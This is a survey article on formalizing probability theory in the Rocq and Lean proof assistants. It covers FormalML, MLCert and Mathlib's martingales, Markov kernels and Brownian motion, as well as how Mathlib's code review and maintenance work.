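Vajjha and colleagues followed a proof by Derman and Sacks that is very short on paper. By Chebyshev's inequality, the size of the noise, |Wₙ|, reaches αₙ with probability at most E[Wₙ²]/αₙ². By a theorem of du Bois-Reymond, the αₙ can shrink slowly enough for these probabilities to have a finite sum. Then, by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, |Wₙ| reaches αₙ only finitely often with probability 1. A theorem of Loève shows that the sum of the noise terms, with adjusted signs, converges. A lemma about ordinary sequences completes the proof.

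The team had to define conditional expectation, the best estimate of a variable X given the information in a smaller sigma-algebra, because Loève's theorem depends on it. For variables with a finite expected square, it is an orthogonal projection, and an existing library built on Coquelicot supplied the geometry. The team extended the definition to non-negative variables by cutting X off at n and taking limits, then to other variables by splitting them into positive and negative parts. They proved linearity, Jensen's inequality, a monotone convergence theorem and the tower law, by which conditioning in two stages gives the same result as conditioning once on the coarser information. They also proved that a factor determined by the known information can move outside the conditional expectation. Loève's proof requires noise terms at different times to be uncorrelated, and the team used this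 last rule to show that they are.

The team defined filtrations, which are growing sequences of sigma-algebras that represent the history of a process, and began a theory of martingales. *FormalML* later announced the martingale convergence theorem and the optional stopping theorem. Under the second theorem's conditions, a gambler in a fair game cannot change the expected winnings by choosing when to stop. Mathlib was getting its own martingale theory at about the same time.

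Some of the work came from gaps in the published mathematics. Derman and Sacks do not say whether Tₙ is a fixed function of the history or may itself be random, so the team proved both versions. Published proofs of du Bois-Reymond's theorem assumed positive terms, but the application also had to allow terms equal to zero.

### Verified bounds for small networks

Bagnall and Stewart's *Certifying the True Error* (2019) presents MLCert, a system in which inputs and weights are fixed-precision numbers. There are finitely many of each, so every expectation is a finite sum and the proofs need no measure theory. The main theorem is a one-sided version of the finite-class bound. This bound holds however the model was chosen, so Bagnall and Stewart could train a network in TensorFlow and import its weights into Coq.

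They worked through the perceptron, a simple linear classifier, and then two networks that recognise handwritten digits, each with one hidden layer of ten units. There were 240,000 training examples and 40,000 test examples, and each guarantee fails with probability at most one in a billion.

| Weights | Bits that specify a network | Training accuracy | True accuracy guaranteed from training data | True accuracy guaranteed from test data |
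|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bit | 15,944 | 92.5% | 77% | 91% |
| 16-bit | 127,104 | 95.8% | 53% | 94% |

The bounds from training data are loose. Training and test accuracy differed by only about 0.1 percentage points in both networks, but the bound on that gap is 15 points for the smaller network and 43 for the larger. With test data the bound is 1.6 points, because it only has to hold for a single fixed classifier. Bagnall and Stewart see a use for the training bound when data are too scarce to set some aside for testing, at least for very small classes of models, but scarce data also make the bound looser.

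Besides the two inequalities mentioned earlier, the proofs take vectors, floating-point numbers and their operations as axioms, and an unverified program counted the correct predictions. OUPL's *MLCert* (2018), the project's code repository, lists Coq 8.8 and one of the project's own libraries as prerequisites. Its last recorded change was in March 2021.

### What the parallel libraries cost

Some of the separate work was reasonable, since Infotheo and Polaris did not need integrals and waiting for MathComp-Analysis would have delayed FormalML by years. But three groups each defined a Lebesgue integral or its equivalent, and both FormalML and MathComp-Analysis contain Chebyshev's inequality. *Lebesgue Induction and Tonelli's Theorem in Coq* (2022) continued Boldo's work with a result about double integrals that overlaps with the Fubini theorem Affeldt and Cohen proved the same year.

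The groups also had trouble keeping track of each other. In 2021 Boldo and colleagues found lemmas like their own in a branch of MathComp-Analysis and complained that sparse documentation and many branches made it hard to tell what had been proved in the library. Affeldt and colleagues' 2025 talk describes FormalML as restricted to finite probability spaces, but its definitions allow any sigma-algebra.

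Work has begun on merging Infotheo with MathComp-Analysis. In *Yet another formal theory of probabilities (with an application to random sampling)*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues describe moving Infotheo's results on convexity into MathComp-Analysis, where they support the inequalities behind the shorter covariance lemma. The team also proved that the expectation of a variable with countably many values is the usual weighted sum, which helps bring finite results into the general theory. Infotheo now builds on MathComp-Analysis, and Rocq Prover's *package coq-infotheo* (2024) listed the dependency by February 2024.

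FormalML would be harder to merge because its probability theorems are about its own types of sigma-algebra, probability space and expectation. For example, when the positive and negative parts of a variable both have infinite expectation, FormalML gives the variable no expectation, while MathComp-Analysis gives it −∞. Someone would have to prove that the definitions agree for integrable variables and then restate the theorems one by one. Facts about sequences and series, such as du Bois-Reymond's theorem, could probably be moved with modest effort, because FormalML uses the real numbers of Rocq's standard library, which satisfy MathComp-Analysis's interface for real numbers.

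Until then, a user who wants FormalML's martingales together with the densities and Markov kernels of MathComp-Analysis has to connect the two libraries or prove one set of results again in the other. Vajjha and colleagues suggested in 2022 that they might rebuild FormalML on one of the newer libraries. Rocq Prover's *package coq-mathcomp-analysis* (2026) lists ten packages that used MathComp-Analysis in January 2026, and FormalML is not among them.

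## Mathlib: how its probability theory was built

Lean's users share one general library, Mathlib, so they have a single theory of integration where Rocq's users have several. Mathlib gained probability fairly late, after measure theory. In *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (2025), Rémy Degenne credits an important piece of the measure theory to Johannes Hölzl, who had written Isabelle's library. In 2019 Hölzl added a sigma-algebra on the set of all measures on a space, a topic he had already worked on in Isabelle. It is the smallest sigma-algebra for which the map from a measure μ to the number μ(B) is measurable, for every measurable set B. It defines what it means for a function whose values are probability measures to be measurable. Hardly anyone used it for the next few years, but much of Mathlib's probability theory now depends on it.

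### Conditional expectation and Doob's theorems

One of the first large pieces of probability theory in Mathlib was a theory of martingales. *A Formalization of Doob's Martingale Convergence Theorems in mathlib* (Ying and Degenne, 2023) describes about 9,200 lines of code, all of which were added to the library.

Ying and Degenne first needed conditional expectation. Let 𝒢 be a smaller sigma-algebra that represents the available information. The conditional expectation of a function f given 𝒢 is a 𝒢-measurable function with the same integral as f over every set in 𝒢. For functions with a finite expected square, it is an orthogonal projection, as in FormalML. Mathlib's analysis section already had orthogonal projections, so this step took only a few lines. They then extended the definition by linearity and continuity to all integrable functions with values in a Banach space. Mathlib's Bochner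 integral came from the same kind of extension, so they rewrote that part of the library as one general construction that gives both the integral and the conditional expectation. Many proofs about integrals then carried over to conditional expectation.

Doob's first convergence theorem is about a martingale f₀, f₁, … for which E|fₙ| never exceeds some number R. It states that fₙ converges with probability 1. The proof counts upcrossings. For a < b, let U(a, b) be the number of times the sequence climbs from below a to above b. Doob's inequality gives

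(b − a)·E[U(a, b)] ≤ supₙ E[max(fₙ − a, 0)] ≤ R + |a|.

The expected number of upcrossings is therefore finite. With probability 1, the sequence crosses each interval with rational endpoints only finitely often, and a bounded sequence with that property has a limit. Sébastien Gouëzel had already proved this last fact for a theorem about differentiating integrals, and Ying and Degenne rearranged their proof to use it.

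Vajjha and colleagues had already proved the same theorem in Rocq in 2022. The second convergence theorem was new to proof assistants. It states that E|fₙ − f| tends to 0 for some limit f exactly when the martingale is uniformly integrable. This means roughly that values above a high enough threshold, the same for every n, contribute almost nothing to E|fₙ|. Without this condition, a martingale can converge with probability 1 while E|fₙ − f| does not tend to 0. For example, a gambler who starts with 1 and stakes everything on each of a series of fair coin flips has 2ⁿ after n flips with probability 2⁻ⁿ and otherwise nothing. The fortune converges to 0 with probability 1, but its expectation is always 1.

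People found problems with some definitions only when they used them. The first definition of uniform integrability required every function to be measurable. A later proof of a law of large numbers needed the definition to cover functions that agree with a measurable function outside a set of probability zero, so it had to change. Stopping times, such as the first moment a gambler holds 100 coins, could not be infinite, even though the gambler may never reach 100. Ying and Degenne had to prove several lemmas twice because of this restriction, and the Lean community warns about it in its guide for new users.

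Martingales alone could not describe their final example. A player chooses among several coins with different biases, and each choice depends on the earlier flips. The distribution of the next reward is therefore itself random, and a Markov kernel is the natural way to express it.

### Markov kernels and a single definition of independence

A Markov kernel κ from a space S to a space T assigns to each point s of S a probability measure κ(s) on T. It must be measurable, which means that κ(s)(B) is a measurable function of s for every measurable subset B of T. Degenne gives the example of weather with two states, "good" and "bad", where measurability is automatic. The next day is good with probability 0.8 after a good day and 0.4 after a bad day. So κ(good) assigns 0.8 to "good" and 0.2 to "bad", while κ(bad) assigns 0.4 to "good" and 0.6 to "bad".

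Kernels can be composed, so applying the weather kernel twice gives the probabilities for two days ahead. Two days after a good day, the probability of good weather is 0.8·0.8 + 0.2·0.4 = 0.72. Combining a distribution μ for today with the kernel κ for tomorrow gives a joint distribution of both days, written μ⊗κ. Mathlib can work with many spaces linked by kernels, whereas textbooks usually put every random variable on one large space Ω and seldom mention it again. Degenne based Mathlib's definition of independence on this kernel approach.

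Let κ be a Markov kernel from S to Ω and μ a measure on S. Random variables X and Y on Ω are independent relative to κ and μ if, for all measurable sets A and B,

κ(s)(X ∈ A and Y ∈ B) = κ(s)(X ∈ A) · κ(s)(Y ∈ B)

for μ-almost every s, that is, for all s outside a set to which μ gives the value zero.

Suppose two distant towns have the same weather today. Given that weather, tomorrow's weather in each town follows the rule above, independently of the other town's. S is today's weather, Ω is the set of possible pairs of tomorrow's weather, and X and Y are tomorrow's weather in the two towns. Let μ give each of today's possible states probability 1/2.

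| Today's weather | First town good | Second town good | Product | Both good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Bad | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Unknown | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

In the first two rows the product equals the joint probability, and the same holds for the other combinations of good and bad, so X and Y are independent relative to κ and μ. This is conditional independence given today's weather. Ordinary independence is the case where S has a single point, and here the kernel's only value would be the averaged distribution in the last row. X and Y are not independent in this sense, because the joint probability is 0.40 and the product is 0.36. Good weather in one town is evidence that today was good, which makes good weather in the other more likely.

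Mathlib therefore has three notions of independence, but Degenne proved each lemma in full only for the kernel version and restated it for ordinary and conditional independence with one-line proofs. The kernel version also prevented proofs from using the wrong sigma-algebra. This is an easy mistake in a direct proof about conditional independence, which involves several sigma-algebras on the same space. With kernels, each space has one sigma-algebra, and Lean rejects a composition if the spaces do not match.

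### Splitting a joint distribution

Recovering conditional independence given an arbitrary sigma-algebra requires a kernel that represents conditioning on it. Such a kernel comes from the disintegration theorem, which Hirata proved in Isabelle for a single joint distribution. Mathlib's version starts from a kernel, so the joint distribution of the two quantities may depend on a further parameter x. The resulting split is measurable in x as well. The second quantity must again take values in a standard Borel space, and either x must range over a countable set or countably many sets must generate the sigma-algebra of the first quantity.

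The proof relies mainly on Doob's convergence theorem. Degenne first divides the space of the first quantity into finitely many cells. Given that the first quantity lies in a cell, the probability that the second lies in a set C is a ratio of two numbers, which causes no measurability problems. Finer and finer divisions produce a sequence of ratios that is a martingale, and the theorem gives its limit. Degenne then builds a probability measure from these limits, starting with the sets (−∞, q] for rational q.

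Mathlib derives its conditional distributions and Bayesian posteriors from this theorem. In the weather example, suppose today's two states are equally likely. If tomorrow's weather is good, the posterior probability that today's was good is (0.5·0.8)/0.6 = 2/3. The posterior is again a Markov kernel, from tomorrow's weather to today's.

This approach loses some generality, because Mathlib defines conditional independence only on standard Borel spaces, where the conditioning kernel exists, while textbooks define it on any probability space. Degenne accepts the restriction because people overwhelmingly use conditional independence where that kernel exists, and he leaves open changing the definition if someone needs a more general one. The restriction will probably rarely matter for machine learning, since the definition covers finite-dimensional real data and all countable sets.

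### Sub-Gaussian variables and divergences

In Mathlib, a random variable X is sub-Gaussian with parameter c if exp(tX) is integrable and E[exp(tX)] ≤ exp(ct²/2) for every real t. The right-hand side is the moment generating function of a normal variable with mean 0 and variance c. The library's version of Hoeffding's lemma uses this definition. In the kernel version, the inequality must hold under κ(s), with the same c, for μ-almost every s.

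This version can handle sums of dependent variables. Suppose that X has parameter c₁, and that Y has parameter c₂ whatever happened before it. Taking the expectation over Y first gives

E[exp(t(X + Y))] ≤ exp(c₂t²/2) · E[exp(tX)] ≤ exp((c₁ + c₂)t²/2),

so X + Y is sub-Gaussian with parameter c₁ + c₂, and nobody had to assume independence. In the weather chain, let Zᵢ be 1 if day i is good and 0 otherwise, and let pᵢ be the probability of a good day given the day before, either 0.8 or 0.4. By Hoeffding's lemma, Zᵢ − pᵢ has parameter 1/4 in both cases. The sum over n days has parameter n/4 and reaches nε with probability at most exp(−2nε²). This is the one-sided bound that held for n independent emails, although the days are dependent.

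Degenne first required exp(tX) to be integrable under κ(s) for almost every s. This is enough for the inequality to make sense but not enough to prove the lemma about sums, because a function can be integrable given each possible past and still have an infinite integral when averaged over the pasts. The definition now requires integrability under the averaged measure.

Entropy fits the same pattern. On a finite set, the entropy of a distribution is H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x), and the entropy of a kernel κ relative to μ is the average of H(κ(x)) over x drawn from μ. If today's two states are equally likely, the entropy of tomorrow's weather is 0.97 bits, which falls to an average of 0.85 bits once today's weather is known. Degenne developed these definitions in a separate project that proved a conjecture of Katalin Marton in additive combinatorics.

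For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, kernels give a chain rule that splits the divergence between two joint distributions into a part for the first step and a part for the second:

KL(μ⊗κ, ν⊗η) = KL(μ, ν) + KL(μ⊗κ, μ⊗η).

Textbooks write the last term as the average of KL(κ(x), η(x)) over x, which requires that quantity to be measurable in x. The form above does not require this and holds on all measurable spaces. Degenne and Lorenzo Luccioli worked this out in another repository. When Degenne wrote in 2025, Mathlib had the definition of the divergence and a few of its properties, and nobody had yet submitted the work on entropy.

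### From single steps to a whole run

An algorithm that searches for the minimum of a function f picks a point, receives a noisy value of f there, uses that value to pick the next point, and so on. One kernel describes each choice given the history, and another describes each noisy value. Combining them gives the distribution of the first n rounds for any fixed n. But the claim that the points converge to a minimizer with probability 1 is about an infinite run, so it has no meaning without a probability measure on infinite runs. This measure cannot be an infinite product measure, because the rounds depend on each other.

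The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem supplies the missing measure. Let X₀, X₁, … be any measurable spaces, and for each n let κₙ be a Markov kernel from X₀ × ··· × Xₙ to Xₙ₊₁. Then there is exactly one Markov kernel from X₀ to the infinite product X₁ × X₂ × ··· under which, for every n, the first n coordinates have the distribution obtained by applying κ₀, …, κₙ₋₁ in turn. An author who needs only a fixed number of rounds can do without the theorem. An author can also take the random variables as given, but someone must still show that such variables exist, because otherwise the result may be vacuous.

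*A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib* (Marion, 2025) follows a standard proof. The kernels determine the probability of each event that depends on finitely many rounds. Marion extends these probabilities to a measure much as Hölzl did for infinite products, by finding a run that belongs to every event in a shrinking sequence whose probabilities stay at or above some ε > 0. Marion uses conditional probabilities to choose the run's values one at a time. There must be a first value x₁ given which the events' conditional probabilities are all still at least ε, then a second value x₂ for which the same holds given both values, and so on. Hölzl had also proved the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem in Isabelle for runs in which every round takes values in the same space.

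Applying kernels in turn was difficult in Lean because it treats (X × Y) × Z and X × (Y × Z), which mathematicians regard as the same set, as different types. A chain of kernels soon requires conversions everywhere. Marion avoided most of them by using kernels that take the whole history up to round a and return the whole history up to round b, with the old part unchanged. The step from a to b followed by the step from b to c then equals the step from a to c, and Lean accepts this equation without conversions. Using the result, Marion proved that the expected value of a quantity, given the first b rounds, equals its expectation when the process is restarted from those b rounds. Choosing kernels that don't depend on the past gives products of infinitely many probability measures. Mathlib previously had only finite products.

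All of this code is in Mathlib, but in 2025 Degenne noted that the library still had no lemmas for deriving properties of a measure from the form of the kernels that produce it. In the weather chain, for example, each kernel depends only on the previous day's weather, so yesterday's and tomorrow's weather should be conditionally independent given today's. Degenne considers such lemmas necessary for formalizing the sequential algorithms used in machine learning.

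### Brownian motion

Brownian motion is the standard model of continuous random movement, with a random position Bₜ at every time t ≥ 0. Its paths are continuous with probability 1, and its positions at any times t₁, …, tₙ have a joint normal distribution with mean 0 and covariances min(tᵢ, tⱼ). It isn't obvious that a process with both properties exists, and Degenne, Ledvinka and colleagues (2025) spend most of their effort in *Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean* proving that one does.

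The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem does not apply here, because real-valued time has no next step. The Kolmogorov extension theorem starts from a distribution of the positions at each finite list of times. If these distributions are consistent, meaning that dropping a time from a list gives the distribution for the shorter list, the theorem produces one measure on the set of all functions of time. Unlike the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, it requires the positions to lie in a well-behaved space, such as the real numbers.

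The team therefore needed normal distributions in n dimensions, and Mathlib had them only in one. A normal distribution with a given covariance matrix exists only if the matrix is positive semidefinite, which here means that Σ aᵢaⱼ·min(tᵢ, tⱼ) is nonnegative for all real numbers a₁, …, aₙ. To see this, let 1ₜ be the function that equals 1 on [0, t] and 0 elsewhere. The integral of 1ₛ·1ₜ is min(s, t), so the sum is the integral of the square of Σ aᵢ1ₜᵢ. Consistency is easier to prove because a linear map takes a normal distribution to a normal distribution, so after dropping a time it is enough to compare means and covariances. The team defined Gaussian measures on all Banach spaces, which is far more general than Brownian motion requires, and proved Fernique's theorem that, for each such measure, exp(C‖x‖²) has a finite expectation for some C > 0.

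The measure from the extension theorem has the right distributions, but the theorem does not guarantee continuous paths. For example, changing the value of a process with continuous paths at one moment, chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 1, gives every path a jump but leaves the distribution at any finite list of times unchanged. The last step is therefore to apply the Kolmogorov–Chentsov theorem, which gives a continuous version of the process.

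Isabelle already had this theorem for processes indexed by real-valued time. Degenne and colleagues proved it for index sets that are metric spaces and can be covered by at most a constant multiple of ε⁻ᵈ balls of radius ε. For real-valued time, where d = 1, a bound on E[|Xₛ − Xₜ|ᵖ] by a multiple of |s − t|^q makes the paths Hölder continuous of every order below (q − 1)/p. The fourth moment of Brownian motion is enough for continuity but gives only orders below 1/4. The team used all the even moments, with p = 2n and q = n, to reach every order below 1/2. Their proof uses chaining, which approximates the index set by ever finer finite grids and follows each point from one grid to the next. They chose it partly because other results can reuse it. Learning theorists use chaining to bound the largest deviation over an infinite class of models.

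The team followed a published proof that treated only p ≥ 1, although the theorem was stated for all p > 0, and added the missing case. They also made random variables easier to work with. Using the statement "X has distribution μ" in Lean used to require separate proofs that X is measurable and that its distribution is μ. A new definition combines the two, and a single lemma now turns an expectation of g(X) into an integral against μ.

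Mathlib gained the set systems behind Carathéodory's theorem, the theorem itself, and the theory of consistent families early enough for Marion to use them. New results on random variables and the independence of processes followed. On 1 December 2025 the team was still moving the rest out of its own repository. The project's plan, *Formalization of a Brownian motion and of stochastic integrals in Lean*, has since grown to include stochastic integrals.

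### Who did the work

The four papers this account draws on name thirteen people as authors or in their acknowledgements, not counting general thanks to Mathlib's contributors and reviewers. The work was unevenly spread among them. Degenne is an author of three of the papers and reviewed the code for the fourth. He also contributed the definitions and theorems in about 10,000 lines on Markov kernels. Gouëzel gave advice or reviewed code for all four, and proposed the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem to Marion as an internship project.

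The formalization of Brownian motion involved the most people. Degenne and Peter Pfaffelhuber began alone with the extension theorem. Before inviting volunteers to claim tasks in the public chat, they wrote a blueprint, a web page that breaks the proof into small lemmas and shows which depend on which. They also fixed the main definitions in Lean, because volunteers who choose different definitions of the same object produce lemmas that do not fit together. David Ledvinka and Marion joined in this way and became authors, and seven others helped.

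Nobody has measured whether the general approach took less work than separate, narrower theories would have. The best evidence for it is how often one project could use another's results. The proof of the disintegration theorem relied on martingales, and both Marion and the Brownian motion team used Carathéodory's theorem. Sometimes generality took no extra work. The extension theorem holds even in spaces where distinct points can be at distance zero, because the Mathlib lemmas it uses already did. The burden fell mostly on the few people who wrote the code, who had to revise definitions and handle Lean's types. Later users can call the ordinary versions of the lemmas without mentioning a kernel.

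## Mathlib: how the library is reviewed and maintained

Once Mathlib's maintainers accept a piece of code, they promise to keep it working indefinitely, whatever later changes in Lean or the rest of the library require. Contributors therefore do not have to maintain the theorems they add. *Mathlib's values*, the Lean community's contributor guidelines, gives this promise as the reason for its strict standards. It treats a complete proof as only "a starting point", because code that breaks easily will take up the maintainers' time for years.

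Mathlib's maintainers have more to look after every year. According to Hales, Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started the library in 2017 from parts of Lean's core library. It had 140,000 lines in 2020, according to a talk Michael Rothgang gave in October 2025. *Maintenance of Lean's mathlib and the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (Brasca, 2022) reported about a million. The library grew from 1.9 million lines in August 2025 to 2.5 million in October 2026, an increase of about four times its size in 2020. *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026) counted 285,000 theorems in August, but this is a less reliable measure because programs generate many of the library's entries, for example by turning a theorem about multiplication into one about addition.

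### From submission to merge

In early 2026 a new contributor submitted 200 lines about the exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times. Mathlib already had the distribution, and the submission would add its moment generating function, mean, variance and memoryless property, P(X > s + t | X > s) = P(X > t). This property means that someone who has already waited s minutes has the same expected remaining wait as someone who has just arrived.

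Contributors write such additions in their own copy of the library and then open a pull request. Servers build Mathlib with the change and check that every proof is complete and that the change neither adds axioms nor tampers with Lean's record of what it has proved. One script labels the pull request by subject, in this case measure theory and probability. Another posts a summary of the change, including any lemmas it renames. Authors who used AI must explain in the description how they used it.

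If the checks succeed, the pull request joins the review queue. A program assigns it to a reviewer who knows the subject and has time, although anyone may review it first. The reviewer leaves comments and labels the pull request "awaiting-author", which takes it off the queue. When the author has dealt with the comments and removed the label, the pull request returns to the queue. The Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* tells authors to expect a first review "within a few weeks", or sooner if the change is small.

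Reviewers pay most attention to definitions, because Lean cannot check whether a definition means what its author intended. They also check whether a theorem could be proved under weaker assumptions and whether each new definition comes with enough small lemmas to be usable. They review names and file locations because users have to guess where to find a result.

When a reviewer is satisfied with a pull request, they recommend it to the maintainers, and only a maintainer can accept it. In August 2026 Mathlib had 28 maintainers and 32 other reviewers. Maintainers can also accept a pull request without a recommendation, and usually do. Rothgang counted 4,986 merged pull requests in his 2025 talk, and reviewers had recommended 1,659 of them before a maintainer accepted them.

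After a maintainer approves a change, a bot called bors combines it with the newest version of the library, builds the result, and merges the change only if the build succeeds. This second build is necessary because other changes have been merged since the author's own checks. If one of them renamed a lemma that the new proofs cite, each change works separately but the two together do not. Building the combined version before each merge ensures that the main version of Mathlib always compiles.

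### Keeping old code working

Contributors often rename results to keep the library consistent. For example, one pull request on the queue in May 2026 proposed changing the lemma name "ord_nat" to "ord_natCast". The old name keeps working for several months so that projects that cite it don't stop compiling at their next update. During that time, Lean shows users a warning with the new name. When a file moves, the old file also stays for a while and directs users to the new location. Baanen and colleagues mention prototype tools that make the replacements automatically.

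This system covers only changes of name. If the maintainers change what a definition means, they repair the proofs inside Mathlib, but developers of downstream projects, the separate repositories that depend on the library, have to repair their own. Isabelle's developers, by contrast, repair every entry in the Archive of Formal Proofs that they break. Baanen and colleagues warn that downstream developers who can't keep up may become unable to contribute their results to Mathlib.

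Combining two downstream projects is also difficult, because each is written for a particular version of Mathlib and a user can load only one version at a time. Someone who wants a generalization bound from one repository and a privacy theorem from another may first have to update one of them. The Mathlib Initiative, founded in 2025 to support the library, listed this problem in its first-year roadmap and planned common standards for when projects update.

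As in the Archive of Formal Proofs, linters catch many problems before a reviewer sees them. Mathlib used 53 linters in 2025. One detects proofs that are likely to break when the library changes. For example, a proof may call "simp", a command that simplifies a statement using whatever suitable lemmas the library has, and then rewrite an expression in the result. If somebody later adds another simplification lemma, "simp" may simplify the statement further and remove the expression that the next step was meant to rewrite. The linter flags such combinations so that the author can choose a proof that is less likely to break.

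Other linters help authors with the mathematics. One flags unused variables, which can reveal that a theorem holds without one of its hypotheses. Another, still a prototype in 2025, warns about subtraction of natural numbers. This subtraction stops at zero, as it does for Mathlib's probabilities, so 3 − 5 is 0 and a theorem that uses it may not mean what its author thinks.

The maintainers also have to keep up with Lean, which has a new release every month and a test version every night. A separate branch of Mathlib follows the nightly versions, so contributors can fix most problems before the monthly release. Sometimes the only quick fix is an unsatisfactory workaround, such as raising the time limit for checking one theorem. Whoever adds the workaround marks it with an "adaptation note", which also gives Lean's developers feedback on their change. If there is no simple workaround, contributors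 can temporarily switch the old behavior back on.

Programmers call this kind of postponed work technical debt. Every week a script counts the adaptation notes and similar marks in Mathlib and posts the totals, and the change since the previous week, in the public chat. It also runs on each pull request, so reviewers can see whether a change adds to the debt. Baanen and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to fix whatever the script counts. The community therefore keeps a separate list of problems that are hard to count, such as top-level folders that no longer make sense.

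Build time needs similar attention, since servers must recheck every file that a change affects. A bot reports when a measurement of build speed changes by 5% or more. Baanen reduced the work of building Mathlib by 19% with one reorganization, which stopped Lean from searching the whole hierarchy of algebraic structures whenever it failed to convert one kind of object into another. Contributors can make a smaller improvement to probability files by replacing the command "measurability", which runs a general proof search to prove that sets and functions are measurable. They have found that a simpler and faster command nearly always works in its place.

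### The move to Lean 4

The largest maintenance task in Mathlib's history was the port from Lean 3 to Lean 4. The two versions are in practice different languages, so none of the library's code worked in the new one. Carneiro wrote a program that translated as much as it could, and a small group rewrote the common proof commands. Starting in October and November 2022, volunteers corrected the translated files one by one. They ported about a million lines in ten months, roughly a dozen files a day.

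To keep up that pace, they used a workaround when a faithful translation failed and left a "porting note" describing the difficulty. When the port ended in the summer of 2023, Mathlib had well over 5,000 such notes. Pietro Monticone sorted them in early 2024. A year later, Anne Baanen, Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin dealt with more than two thirds of them in three months, helped by new Lean features that had made many workarounds unnecessary. About 1,500 notes remained in the summer of 2025.

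Projects built on Mathlib had to port their own code from Lean 3 to Lean 4, but they did not have to port the library's foundations themselves. A small project that had built its own measure theory in Lean 3 would have had to translate it alone or give it up. The port of Mathlib depended on months of coordinated volunteer work, which nobody had promised in advance.

### Why reviewers ask for general results

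Mathlib's reviewers want definitions that cover as many cases as reasonably possible, and theorems with weak hypotheses and strong conclusions. *Mathlib's values* defends this policy partly on the grounds that it saves work. Whoever applies a theorem has to prove its hypotheses, so removing one saves effort each time someone uses the theorem. General definitions are also less likely to need replacing later, as the first definition of uniform integrability did, and each replacement can break other people's code.

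Rothgang illustrates weak hypotheses with a theorem about integrals, the change-of-variables formula. For a function f that is differentiable and one-to-one on a measurable set s, it states that

∫ g(y) dy over f(s) = ∫ |det f′(x)| · g(f(x)) dx over s.

Mathlib's version does not need the usual textbook assumptions that s is open, that f has a continuous derivative and that g is integrable. Integrability is unnecessary because Mathlib defines the integral of a non-integrable function as 0. If the function on the left is not integrable, neither is the one on the right, so both sides are 0 and the equation still holds. Users therefore don't have to prove that g is integrable before applying the theorem, although the same convention requires extra proofs elsewhere.

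The policy can also delay useful results. In the Lean community's chat, one user complained about a pull request on the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a product of two rotations or reflections and a stretching along the axes. The user thought the maintainers would already have merged it if reviewers had not insisted on maximum generality. Meanwhile, anyone who needed the decomposition would have to build it again. The user pointed out that Mathlib could instead accept a narrow version and leave the general one to whoever wanted it, but conceded that this also had serious drawbacks and did not recommend it.

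The maintainers' answer follows from their promise to look after the code. If Mathlib accepts a narrow version and other results depend on it, the maintainers must adapt all of those results when the general version arrives. Seven prominent members of the community, including Commelin and Degenne, took a stricter position in an October 2026 essay on AI-written formalization. Alonso (2026), in *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right*, summarizes their view that a poor formalization of known results is worse than none. They would rather discard deficient AI-written code and redo it with AI's help than clean it up.

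This argument is strongest for basic definitions, such as independence, which hundreds of later results depend on. It is weaker for a theorem that few others will cite, because the delay is certain and the extra generality may never be used. Reviewers have some discretion. Degenne, for example, did not insist on the most general form of Hoeffding's lemma.

### Too few reviewers

Many contributors are volunteers, and most maintainers also have teaching or administrative duties. Rothgang's two talks, given ten months apart, show that the number of reviewers is growing more slowly than the library.

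| | October 2025 | August 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems | 230,000 | 285,000 | 24% |
| Contributors | 650 | 770 | 18% |
| Reviewers, including maintainers | 53 | 60 | 13% |
| Maintainers | 26 | 28 | 8% |

The number of open pull requests has risen faster than any of these. Mathlib had just over 500 in 2022, 1,065 in September 2024 according to its *Mathlib review and triage dashboard*, and about 1,500 in August 2025. Most are not waiting for a reviewer, since their authors may still be working on them or have comments to answer, and some depend on another pull request. In 2022, about 160 of the 500 were waiting for review. Even so, when a newcomer asked in March 2025 whether a pull request had stalled, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied in the Lean community's chat (2025) that 1,300 others were open and that some of his own had gone unreviewed for a month.

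The maintainers have tried several remedies. After trouble with the queue, Commelin (2022), in *mathlib organization*, announced changes to the review process, including the subject labels. The community also gained a team of reviewers who could take over part of the maintainers' work. Two years later Commelin and Rothgang built the dashboard, which Commelin (2024), in *queueboard*, presented as a way to remove bottlenecks. GitHub, the website that hosts Mathlib, shows only when a pull request was last updated, and even adding a label counts as an update, so a neglected pull request can look active. The dashboard adds up the time each one has spent waiting for review.

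The Mathlib Initiative planned to use a donation to pay research mathematicians as reviewers. In *Mathlib initiative announcement discussion*, a chat thread opened by Massot (2025), Oliver Nash described the Initiative as a group whose job is to support Mathlib and its maintainers. The maintainers still decide what enters the library.

In its roadmap for October 2025 to September 2026, the Mathlib Initiative called the review queue the main constraint on Mathlib's growth. About 300 pull requests were waiting, with a median wait of around two weeks. The Initiative aimed to answer within a week in 90% of review rounds by September 2026. A round begins when an author submits a pull request or finishes responding to comments, and it ends with the next review. A pull request that goes through five rounds could therefore spend a month in review even if every round met the target.

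It is unclear whether the Initiative met this target. The quarterly figures on response times promised in the roadmap would settle the question. The Lean community's *The mathlib review queue*, a list of waiting pull requests, suggests that the Initiative was still far from meeting it four months before the deadline. On 13 May 2026, 22 of the 26 pull requests at the top of the list had been in their current state for more than a week. These 26 had gone the longest without an update, so they are a poor guide to the typical wait.

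The pull request on the exponential distribution was among them. It had spent 32 days in review and had last changed state 17 days earlier, so its current round had probably lasted more than twice the target time. Twenty of the other 25 had spent longer in review. Even 200 lines of standard material about a common distribution can therefore take more than a month, though one example can't establish a typical wait for probability. A learning project that needs such a result sooner has to keep its own copy and replace it later.

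The shortage also limits what Mathlib covers. Rothgang calls the library's scope controversial and says it depends partly on the maintainers' expertise and on how much they can review. A specialized theorem about learning may therefore have to stay outside Mathlib, even if it is well written. LeanPool, a newer collection of Lean projects, could take some of this work. Rothgang compares it to the Archive of Formal Proofs because its projects may contain duplicate or conflicting definitions.

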